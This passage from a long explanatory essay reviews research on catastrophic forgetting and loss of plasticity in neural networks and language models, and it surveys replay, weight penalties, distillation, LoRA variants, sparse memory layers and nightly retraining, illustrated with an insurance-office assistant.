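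The choice of goal largely guarantees the result. Their algorithm measures interactivity as how much an agent reduces its prediction error by continuing to learn, compared with an agent that has stopped. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero by definition, even though it might still process insurance claims perfectly well. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) likewise proposes that in a good test environment, the best agent of limited size should never stop learning. That requirement is sensible for a test of continual learning, but it isn't evidence that the real world has this property.

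The hypothesis is harder to defend for a large model that its developer retrains occasionally. Suppose that 2 percent of the facts the model needs go out of date every month. If the developer retrains it every six months, an average of about 6 percent of those facts will be out of date; if monthly, about 1 percent. The developer doesn't have to start from scratch each time. Hou and colleagues describe a method that lets models with up to 10 billion parameters learn from new text, mixed with a little of the old, with almost no loss on the original material. For knowledge that changes slowly and that many customers need, occasional retraining may be nearly as good as constant learning.

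A model can also adapt between rounds of retraining without changing its weights. If its context window contains the last few repair bills, it may be able to infer which region it is dealing with and adjust its estimate. The big world hypothesis implies that something in the system has to keep changing, but that could be the contents of the context window or a file of notes.

The hypothesis is more convincing for local knowledge. A developer's next round of training is unlikely to include one garage's habits or one manager's preferences, and both may have changed by the time the new model is released. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". But if the world is too big for the agent, retaining everything would be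 a mistake. The assistant would have to decide which old knowledge to give up. The formulas for forgetting above, however, count any increase in error on old material as a loss, even if nobody needs that material again.

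## Laboratory measurements of forgetting

Researchers can explain mathematically how training a neural network on new material can damage its old knowledge, but they have to train networks to measure the damage. Psychologists did this first, because they wanted to know whether neural networks could serve as models of human memory.

### The first experiments

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. According to Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), the network first trained on 17 sums involving the number 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums involving the number 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100 percent to 20 percent. After five more rounds it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of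 the old sums right.

People forget much more gradually under similar conditions. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones only slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task modelled on this experiment, it again lost the old pairs almost at once.

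Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks of several types and sizes. He also found that as the networks learned more, they often got worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas extra study normally makes people better at this.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were tiny and had been trained only on the task. The scoring was also harsh. A network failed an item if any output unit was more than 0.5 from the correct value, so it could score zero after losing only part of what it had learned.

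Animals can forget abruptly too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to switch to 8, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. Rats have a hippocampus, so a hippocampus evidently doesn't protect every kind of learning.

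### Networks that stop being able to learn

Loss of plasticity shows up only in much longer experiments. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues paired 1,000 categories of photographs to make about half a million possible tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 new ones. They never tested it on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not affect the score.

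The network got worse at learning tasks as the sequence went on, even though the tasks didn't get harder. It scored up to 88 percent on early tasks but roughly 77 percent by the 2,000th, about as well as a linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The decline depended on the length of the sequence of tasks, and some networks improved at first.

A network's performance can deteriorate even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard reinforcement learning method. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then deteriorated, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding to any input, others had become near copies of each other, and the weights had grown large.

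The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus an occasional replacement of units that contribute little. The algorithm keeps a running score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with a low score has little effect on the rest of the network. Every so often, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from replacement for a while, because its zero outgoing weights give it the lowest possible score. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 training steps in a layer of 512.

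With this change, the network kept learning new image tasks well through all 5,000 that the researchers tested. They conclude that lasting learning requires a random ingredient that gradient descent lacks, but their own results make that doubtful as a general rule. L2 regularization, a decades-old technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step and involves no randomness, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, though it did less well on the walking robot.

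The decline may also have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, distinguish networks that can no longer fit new material from networks that fit it well but behave so chaotically that they fail on new examples. When Dohare's paper appeared, nobody had tested large language models this systematically because it would have been too expensive. In smaller networks, at least, loss of plasticity seems to need only a modest repair rather than a breakthrough. But the repair doesn't prevent forgetting, and resetting little-used units could even remove knowledge that a network needs only rarely.

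### Twenty facts, one at a time

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, ran a modern counterpart of the addition experiment. They taught twenty invented facts to Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA correction without any old examples and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next.

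The experiment compared two kinds of training material. The first repeated a single sentence stating a fact, in two fixed formats. The second contained 24 different examples: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, descriptions of its consequences, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test questions were new to the model, and some required reasoning. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to say that the container would melt, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact about the metal. Right after learning a fact by repetition, the model scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient than strict grading, which means that it could often recite the fact but not use it. With varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much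 repetition didn't make the model better at using a fact.

After learning all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned every fact by repetition, and 46 percent if it had learned them from varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

One might suppose that varied examples produce a more durable memory. To check, the researchers taught the model one fact, then ten others, and varied the training material for the first fact and for the later ones independently. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows how often the model could still answer questions about the first fact:

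| Training on the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by an average of 37.6 points, while using them for the first fact made no clear difference. Whether the model kept a fact therefore depended almost entirely on later changes to its weights. Even if an office taught its assistant about the garage thoroughly, a careless update about parking permits might still make the assistant forget it.

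Varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less. Repeated training steps on the same sentence move the weights in much the same direction, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that 24 such steps produce a larger total change than 24 steps on different examples. In the simple model of forgetting, the damage grows with the square of that change. The researchers did not hold the size of the change constant, so they can't say how much of the benefit came from variety itself.

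The researchers also tried distillation, giving the new fact to the teacher, a copy of the model, but not to the student. When the teacher wrote the practice answers in advance (off-policy distillation), the student later answered 13 percent of questions about earlier facts correctly. When the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next token (on-policy distillation), it answered 27 to 31 percent correctly. Direct training on the varied examples did better than both, at 46 percent.

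Another attempt used a penalty to make each LoRA correction act on different directions from the earlier ones. The corrections overlapped by less than 1 percent without the penalty, so there was little overlap to remove. The penalty cut that overlap by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required the model to apply earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

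Learning the twenty facts also somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Even with varied examples, its average score on 100 unrelated questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. That is a large loss for twenty sentences that would have fitted easily into the context window. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91 percent of questions correctly under lenient grading.

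### Erased or out of reach

A network that gives wrong answers about a fact may still contain it. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured hidden memories by how much faster people relearned something than they had first learned it. A century later, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg tried this on neural networks. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, although French notes that later experiments also found deeper forgetting.

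O'Neill and colleagues looked for hidden memories in the probabilities their model assigned to sentences. Teaching the model a fact by repetition made a plain statement of that fact more likely. In 54 cases, the model failed every question at the end of the sequence about a fact it had learned this way, but a median of 69 percent of the original gain in likelihood remained.

The gain was measured on a logarithmic scale, so the probability itself may have fallen by much more than 31 percent. Suppose training had made a sentence 22,000 times as likely. Keeping 69 percent of the logarithmic gain would leave it about 1,000 times as likely as before training. That would still be a strong trace of the fact, even though the sentence would be 22 times less likely than just after training.

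About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later, which suggests that the newer fact was interfering with the older one. But the researchers did not recover the old answers, and a model may assign a high probability to a complete sentence without being able to produce the right answer to a question, just as people often recognise a name that they could not have recalled.

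*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's performance as the sum of its underlying knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. The paper defines spurious forgetting as a decline in task alignment without a loss of knowledge. In such cases, brief training on a few old examples can restore the lost performance. Freezing the network's lower layers during training largely prevents the loss.

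The most direct evidence comes from *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), in which a model partly recovered old facts without further training on them. The researchers trained a transformer on short biographies of invented people, with details such as each person's home town. Group A came from one set of towns and group B from another. They then trained the model only on new people from B's towns. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned much about the new people, partly recovered as it learned about them, and then slowly declined. When the new people came from both sets of towns, recall of group A showed only the slow decline.

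Their explanation is that questions about home towns all look alike. The model first learns from the new biographies that the answer is usually one of group B's towns, and because the questions are so similar, this shifts its internal state in the same direction for every person, old or new. The model then gives the wrong towns for group A, but its internal state still contains what distinguishes one person from another.

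By holding signals at a fixed size, normalisation makes the shift more harmful at first and later helps to reverse it. If the part of the signal that identifies a person has size σ, and the common shift has size s and points in an unrelated direction, normalisation reduces the identifying part to

σ / √(s² + σ²)

With σ = 1 and a shift of s = 3, the identifying part is 0.32. The shift almost hides the information about individuals, which does no harm while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned who comes from where, it needs that information, so training reduces the shift. At s = 0.5, the identifying part returns to 0.89 for both the old and the new people. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each person build up and cause the slow decline, which doesn't reverse.

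Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by subtracting the common shift from the model's output scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also taught random employers and cities for invented people to OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its older knowledge again collapsed, recovered and slowly declined.

But when they taught it which companies make certain real products, the older knowledge never came back. They think this is because the kind of product helps predict the kind of company, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. Removing the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair required no old examples, but the model also lost some of its new knowledge.

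Some forgetting in language models is therefore loss of access, and some is erosion. The proportions probably vary with the material. Knowledge in an insurance office may resemble the products more than the random biographies, because it is full of patterns. For example, garages in the same chain may overcharge in the same way. An assistant that learned these patterns could lose access to older knowledge and not regain it through further work. The office can't use the knowledge in either case, but the difference matters to researchers because lost access might need only a small correction to each update, whereas eroded facts would have to be learned again.

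### Whether larger models forget less

For scaling to solve the memory problem, forgetting must shrink as models grow, or at least become easier to prevent. Early results with image recognition were encouraging. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues at Google reported that pretrained networks forgot less the larger they were and the more data they had trained on. Larger networks' representations of different categories overlapped less, which should reduce interference.

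Results for language models are much less consistent. Hou and colleagues report that a study by Yun Luo's group found that forgetting during repeated fine-tuning increased with model size, from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, cite an earlier version of the same study as evidence that larger models forget less. That appears to be a mistake, because *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also lists the study as finding more forgetting in larger models.

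Shenfeld and his co-authors fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost old abilities as they gained accuracy on the new task, and the trade-off was the same at each size. *CapTrack* (2026), which compares many abilities across several families of models, finds no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Small models lost more of their ability to cite sources properly, but for most abilities the training method and data mattered more than size.

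Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure forgetting. Suppose that after training on a new task, a large model falls from 80 to 70 percent on an earlier test and a small one falls from 40 to 34. The large model has lost more points, 10 compared with 6, but a smaller share of its original score, 12.5 percent compared with 15. Researchers could report either model as the more forgetful. The comparison also depends on whether they stop training both models after the same number of steps or when both have learned the new task equally well.

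The effect of pretraining is disputed too. In the early 1990s, Ken McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared in small networks first trained on a random sample of similar material, provided the material was regular enough. This may explain why modern language models rarely fail as completely as McCloskey and Cohen's network did. But in 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo performed worse after fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

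Larger networks seem to lose somewhat less plasticity. Dohare and colleagues compared networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on a series of 150 tasks. The smallest declined most, but even the largest declined a little.

None of these measurements settles whether scaling alone will stop forgetting. The largest language model tested, among those with a stated size, had 14 billion parameters, and leading companies' models are probably far larger.

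### From twenty facts to a year of work

An employee who learned five useful facts a day would learn about 1,250 in a working year, more than sixty times the twenty that O'Neill and colleagues taught their model. The model's general score fell by almost 19 points over those twenty facts. At that rate, it would reach zero before the hundredth fact. The decline would probably slow before then, but twenty facts are too few to tell where it would level off.

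In other ways the experiment was harder than office work. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, whereas the fact that a garage inflates its estimates is easy to reconcile with what a language model knows about garages. Each invented fact also came up for training only once, while an employee would see the garage's bills every month. In linear models, at least, such repetition greatly reduces forgetting. A company could also collect a week's new facts, mix them with old material and check the updated model before using it.

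The experiments also tested mostly facts, but much of what an employee learns in a year is skill, which 24 example sentences could hardly teach. In a more realistic test, researchers would update a leading model every night for a year on a real office's work, then examine it on cases from both the first month and the last. Researchers outside the AI companies could run that test only on models with public weights.

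## Experiments that protect old knowledge while training on new

Most experiments on forgetting used ordinary training, which does nothing to protect what a network already knows. Researchers can add protection by having the network rehearse old material, limiting how much its weights or outputs change, choosing training examples that disturb it less, or storing new knowledge in separate weights.

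### Rehearsing old material

If replay gives the old examples a share r of the emphasis in training, the network minimises

(1 − r) L_new + r L_old

The two-weight network that scored insurance claims needed only one old example to recover, because its old task involved only one kind of claim. A language model would have to rehearse a sample of everything it has learned. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object that the sample must keep growing as the model gains experience. Modern models also go through several stages of training, so a developer needs some examples to preserve general knowledge and others to preserve the ability to follow instructions.

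Sometimes a company can't keep any old examples. An insurance office, for instance, may have to delete customers' medical details. In generative replay, the model produces its own practice material instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* while teaching a language model 100 sets of questions and answers in a row. They started every training example with the same special marker, so the model learned to produce a complete example from the marker alone. Before each new set, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate 300 examples this way. The model then trained on the new set while also learning to match the copy's probabilities for each next token in the generated examples. These probabilities hold more information than the words alone because they include the likely alternatives.

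A model can rehearse only what it still remembers, and any mistakes in its examples go into the next round of training. The examples also cover few of the old questions. By the last set the model had trained on up to 9,900 of them, so even 300 perfect examples without duplicates would have covered only 3 percent.

### Penalties on important weights

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017. When the network has finished its old task, the algorithm records the value wᵢ* of each weight. It also estimates an importance Fᵢ, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on the old task depend on that weight. Training on the new task then minimises

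L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is an estimate of how much the old error will rise, based on the curvature in each weight's direction. The algorithm needs no old examples after it has estimated the importances, but it stores two extra numbers for every weight.

In the two-weight network, ordinary repair claims depend only on w₁, so the importances are 1 and 0. Starting from (1, 0), training on the garage's claim minimises

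½(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ + 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −2), so training now leads there for any positive λ, and the network scores both claims correctly. Plain training ended at (0.04, −1.28), which made the old claim's score wrong.

The example is unusually easy because the old task depends on a single weight. Suppose the network learns the garage's claim first, which takes it from (0, 0) to (−0.6, −0.8). That claim depends on both weights, with importances of 0.36 and 0.64. When ordinary claims follow, their error doesn't depend on w₂ and the penalty discourages changing it, so it stays at −0.8. With λ = 1, w₁ settles at 0.58. Ordinary claims then score 0.58 instead of 1, and the garage's claim scores −0.29 instead of −1. The weights (1, −2) would still be right for both, but finding them requires the information that a fall in w₂ can offset a rise in w₁, which the algorithm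 discards by keeping only one importance value per weight.

Large models have this problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only a version of elastic weight consolidation to protect old knowledge, it correctly answered an average of 3.3 percent of the questions at the end, compared with 1.2 percent without protection. On two of their three datasets, this protection also made new material harder to learn.

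Better estimates of each weight's importance might reduce forgetting. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trace each prediction back through the network, assign every weight a share of the credit, and make smaller updates to the weights with the largest shares. They report less forgetting than with earlier methods. When they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter model to write summaries and another to complete computer code, the two tasks relied on largely different weights. But when a single copy learned the tasks in sequence, the important weights overlapped much more. Any method that protects important weights must then restrict changes to some of the weights that the new task needs to change.

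### Matching the earlier model's outputs

A developer can restrict what the model does instead of restricting its weights. Learning without Forgetting, a method that Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem developed for image recognition, keeps a frozen copy of the earlier model and trains the new one to give similar outputs. This is distillation with the model's past self as the teacher. The usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence,

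KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to output y. It is zero when all the probabilities agree. Running the extra copy adds roughly a third to the computation.

The method compares the two models only on new material, which limits what it can protect. In the two-weight network, the earlier model gives the garage's claim a score of 0.6, while the new target is −1. If matching the old score counts as much as reaching the new target, the network settles halfway between them, at −0.2, and its score for ordinary claims falls to 0.52. Stopping the training halfway gives the same result.

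Language models benefit somewhat more, because a sentence about the garage also contains many words whose old probabilities don't conflict with the new fact. When Zhang's group used output matching alone, the model could answer 4.2 percent of the questions afterward.

### Training on the model's own answers

Another approach is to choose training examples that change the model less. *RL's Razor* compares ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers written by others, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They repeated each method with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on unrelated tests, while fine-tuning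 lowered them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

To find out why, the researchers ran a much smaller experiment. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. For the digits, the network only had to get odd or even right, so any even number counted as correct for a picture of a 4. The task therefore had many equally accurate solutions.

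Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives "4" a probability of 60 percent, "2" 10 percent and "9" 30 percent. It could become 99 percent accurate by moving probability from "9" to the other two in their existing proportions, which would raise "4" to about 85 percent and "2" to about 14 percent. The KL divergence from the old outputs to the new ones would then be 0.78. If it instead trained on labels that happened to be "2" every time, it might end up with 98 percent for "2" and 1 percent for each of the others. It would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be 3.25.

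Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it strengthens correct answers the network already gives. In the small experiment, the divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71 percent.

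In the most convincing test, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's outputs, then fine-tuned on those labels. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the answers it trains on. In another comparison, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers forgot about as little as the full method. Teaching a model to avoid wrong answers written by another model didn't give the same protection.

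*RL's Razor* doesn't explain how a larger shift on the new task damages old knowledge, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds in the largest models. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score answers and a model that sometimes gets them right by itself. An assistant could practise writing clearer letters this way, but it would be unlikely to discover by trial and error which local garage overcharges.

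Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get around the need for scores by using one model in two roles:

1. The student sees only a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the question together with an expert's example answer.
3. For each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

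The student thus learns from its own answers, and the expert's example affects it only through the teacher. The method depends on a teacher that answers well and is close to the original model. In a test on choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42 percent of the problems alone and 100 percent with the relevant example in its context window. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's answers and found sound reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't simply copying. The teacher's outputs differed from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the expert answers.

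Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on tool use, science questions and clinical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill while keeping the earlier ones, whereas its performance on each skill dropped under ordinary fine-tuning as soon as it began the next.

That is close to what an office assistant needs, but a year's work would require far more than three skills. The result also may not carry over to isolated facts, since O'Neill and colleagues found that direct training on varied examples preserved invented facts better than this kind of distillation. Self-distillation also depends on what the model can do with an example in front of it, so if no example enables the teacher to spot a troublesome letter, the student can learn little from it.

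### Separate weights for new material

Interference should also shrink if new knowledge is stored in different weights from old knowledge. LoRA seems well suited to this because it trains a small correction and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to a study that Lin and colleagues cite, models fine-tuned with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned ones but also learn less.

For a series of lessons, developers must decide what happens to the correction after each one. They can keep training the same correction, so that the weights after every lesson are

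W₀ + BA

All the lessons then share one small table of numbers. With merged LoRA, developers add the finished correction to the main weights and start a new one:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + BₜAₜ

Each lesson gets a new correction, and the combined change can be much more complex than one small correction allows. But later lessons still alter weights that earlier ones depend on, and removing the latest correction no longer restores the original model.

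Orthogonal LoRA, or O-LoRA, keeps every correction separately and penalises a new one for acting on the same input directions as earlier ones. In the two-weight network, ordinary claims used the direction (1, 0), so a correction restricted to (0, 1) would lead directly to (1, −2). The drawback is that storage grows with every lesson. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, each correction with 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A adds 262,144 numbers, so 100 lessons add 26 million, more than the table itself contains. The penalty can also have little benefit, since O'Neill and colleagues found very little overlap for it to remove.

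Lin and colleagues separate new knowledge much more finely. They replaced one layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model with a memory layer containing a million slots. Each slot has a trainable key and value. For each token, the layer combines the values of the 32 slots whose keys match best, and it does this four times in parallel. This resembles how the hippocampus uses only a few of its cells for each memory.

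Training every slot that a new fact activates still causes forgetting, because some slots do general work such as helping with grammar. The researchers therefore rank slots with a formula from document search. It identifies words that are common in one document but rare elsewhere, and here slots take the place of words:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log [(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

c(i) is the number of times the new material activates slot i, and Σ c(j) is the total for all slots. N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that activate the slot. Lin's group used 1,000 batches. A slot that accounts for 2 percent of the activations but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A slot that accounts for 0.5 percent and appears in only 9 batches scores 0.023. For each fact, training changes the values of the 500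 highest-ranked slots, or 0.05 percent of the pool, and freezes everything else.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using many rewordings of each, then measured how much its score fell on a separate test of general knowledge. Full fine-tuning lowered the score by 89 percent and LoRA by 71 percent. Sparse memory fine-tuning lowered it by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Each method used the weight-update rule that suited it best, but the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all of them used the same rule.

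Existing language models don't have such a layer, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to pretrained models and reports rapid learning with little forgetting. Full fine-tuning badly damaged the same models' ability to solve school mathematics problems. It isn't clear whether the slots would stay separate over years of use, or whether a skill would fit into a few hundred of them. The tests so far mostly concern facts, which are easier to assign to particular slots than a feel for how claims develop.

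### A hundred lessons in a row

Zhang and colleagues ran the most demanding test of these methods together. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 100 lessons in sequence, going through each lesson ten times. They kept no questions or answers from earlier lessons. At the end, they tested the model on every lesson without indicating which lesson a question came from.

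They repeated this with three datasets. The first paired random strings of characters, so the model had to memorise each pair individually. The second contained invented facts about subjects such as fictional lighthouses and their keepers. The third contained real questions from ten public collections that the model had got wrong in all five attempts. Each lesson had 100 questions in the first two datasets and 50 in the third.

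The model could answer nearly all the questions immediately after most lessons, so low final scores were mainly due to forgetting. The table shows the average final accuracy across the three datasets. Synaptic intelligence is a penalty like elastic weight consolidation, but it treats a weight as important if small changes to it during training reduced the error a lot.

| Protection | Questions still answered correctly after 100 lessons |
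|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 2.6% |
| Merged LoRA | 2.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 3.3% |
| Output matching | 4.2% |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 7.1% |
| Generative replay | 8.1% |
| Generative replay and merged LoRA | 32.4% |
| Generative replay, output matching, synaptic intelligence and merged LoRA | 34.9% |

To find out what each method contributed, the researchers used a factorial design that tested all 16 on/off combinations of generative replay, output matching, synaptic intelligence and merged LoRA. When merged LoRA was off, a single shared LoRA correction replaced it. They ran each combination three times on each dataset, for a total of 144 runs, then compared the eight combinations that included a given method with the eight that didn't. By this measure, replay added 9.5 to 19.3 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and merged LoRA added 5.9 to 20.5.

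The design also reveals interactions, in which the effect of one method depends on another. Replay and merged LoRA worked far better together than their separate gains would suggest:

| Dataset | Neither | Replay only | Merged LoRA only | Sum of the two gains | Both | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 1.0% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 3.9 points | 16.6% | 15.6 points |
| Invented facts | 1.4% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 7.7 points | 32.4% | 31.0 points |
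| Real questions | 1.3% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 13.9 points | 48.2% | 46.9 points |

The combination did even better than multiplying the separate gains would predict. For the invented facts, replay raised accuracy about 5.4-fold and merged LoRA about 2.1-fold. Multiplying those gains would give 16 percent accuracy, but the combination reached 32 percent. A plausible reason is that replay provides examples of what to preserve, while merged LoRA gives the training process more freedom to fit old and new material at once. A model that remembers more may also generate better practice examples, which would help it remember still more. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

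Small reductions in forgetting per lesson also compound. Zhang's group measured how many later lessons it took for accuracy on a lesson to fall by half. For the random strings, this half-life was 1 lesson without protection, 4 with the best single method and 19 with the best combination. If the rate of forgetting were constant, a half-life of 4 would mean losing 16 percent of the remaining accuracy with each new lesson, and a half-life of 19 would mean losing 3.6 percent. For the real questions, the best combination had a half-life of 44 lessons.

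Adding more protection didn't always help. Output matching reduced the benefit of replay on the two ordinary-language datasets. Synaptic intelligence fits poorly with merged LoRA, because its importance scores refer to numbers in a correction that no longer exists after merging. The researchers present the four-part combination as their best because only it ranked in the top three on every dataset. Leaving out output matching gives a slightly higher average, 37.2 percent, but results varied enough between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

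This is good evidence that human-level memory might come from combining known methods instead of from one great discovery. All four methods were several years old and none achieved much alone, so anyone who had tested them separately could easily have concluded that the field needed a new idea.

But the best combination still lost about two thirds of what it had learned. The test was also lenient, because it reused the training questions, and a model can recite an answer without being able to use it. The model's other abilities suffered more. Before the lessons, it averaged 69.4 percent on four tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After training on either of the datasets in ordinary language, a strong combination with merged LoRA averaged about 13 percent. Replacing merged LoRA with orthogonal LoRA raised this to between 27 and 29 percent, still far too low for an assistant that has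 to calculate a settlement.

The model had far more space than it needed. Storing 10,000 random four-character answers takes about 30 kilobytes, which could fit in roughly 66,000 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. This model had 4 billion parameters.

### Retraining on everything

A developer who keeps the old material can avoid much of this trouble by training on all of it again. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 methods, but their rules excluded this one. Their results therefore show how hard it is to learn in sequence without old examples, and don't measure how well a company could do if it kept them. All 25,000 questions and answers in their three datasets would probably fit in a few megabytes of plain text.

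The cost of retraining depends on what "everything" includes. Meta reported that training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 1.46 million hours of H100 processor time. At $2 an hour, that is about $3 million, so nobody would repeat the training just to add one office's new information about a garage.

The office could instead go back to the released model each time and train it on all the office's material so far, mixed with general text. Suppose an employee's year produces 1,250 facts, and each needs 24 examples of 50 tokens. That comes to 1.5 million tokens. Adding 19 parts of general text for each part of office material raises the total to 30 million. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass with an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly an hour on one H100. If the office retrained every working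 night on everything so far, it would use about 125 hours over the year, at a cost of $250. Ten passes each night would raise the year's cost to $2,500.

Because each night starts from the same released model, damage from one night doesn't carry over to the next. The model could still lose general ability during a single night's training, which is why the general text matters. The method for large models that Hou and colleagues describe also mixes in a little old text, and it again increases the size of the training steps, which developers have usually reduced to almost nothing by the end of pretraining. Keeping the examples also lets the office train a better model on them when one comes out, whereas knowledge that exists only in the old model's weights is harder to transfer.

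Retraining therefore looks sufficient when new knowledge consists mostly of facts, a day's delay is acceptable and the law allows the company to keep its records. It suits a single office better than a service with millions of customers, because each customer would need a separate run and separate weights. Each round also takes more computation than the last. If each day adds the same amount of material, n rounds take about n/2 times as much computation as training on each day's material once. After ten years of nightly updates, that factor would be about 1,250, although the office could reduce it by retraining weekly or dropping old cases.

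Deciding what to train on is harder. The calculation depends on somebody turning each day's experience into good examples. A supervisor can do that for the garage's prices, but nobody in the office can write down how to recognise a troublesome letter. The office could keep every letter with the outcome of its claim and train the model to predict the outcome from the letter. For other skills, the records may not include what the employee noticed, and someone, or perhaps the model itself, would have to work out the lesson.

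## Experiments with models that update themselves while in use

If an office retrains its AI assistant every night, someone has to prepare the examples, and nothing the assistant reads in the morning can affect its weights until the evening. Several research groups have built models that change some of their own weights as they read. Hou and colleagues note that other ways of using extra computation on a question, such as sampling many answers and picking the best, usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. But in most of the designs that update weights during reading, the changes are also temporary.

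### Titans

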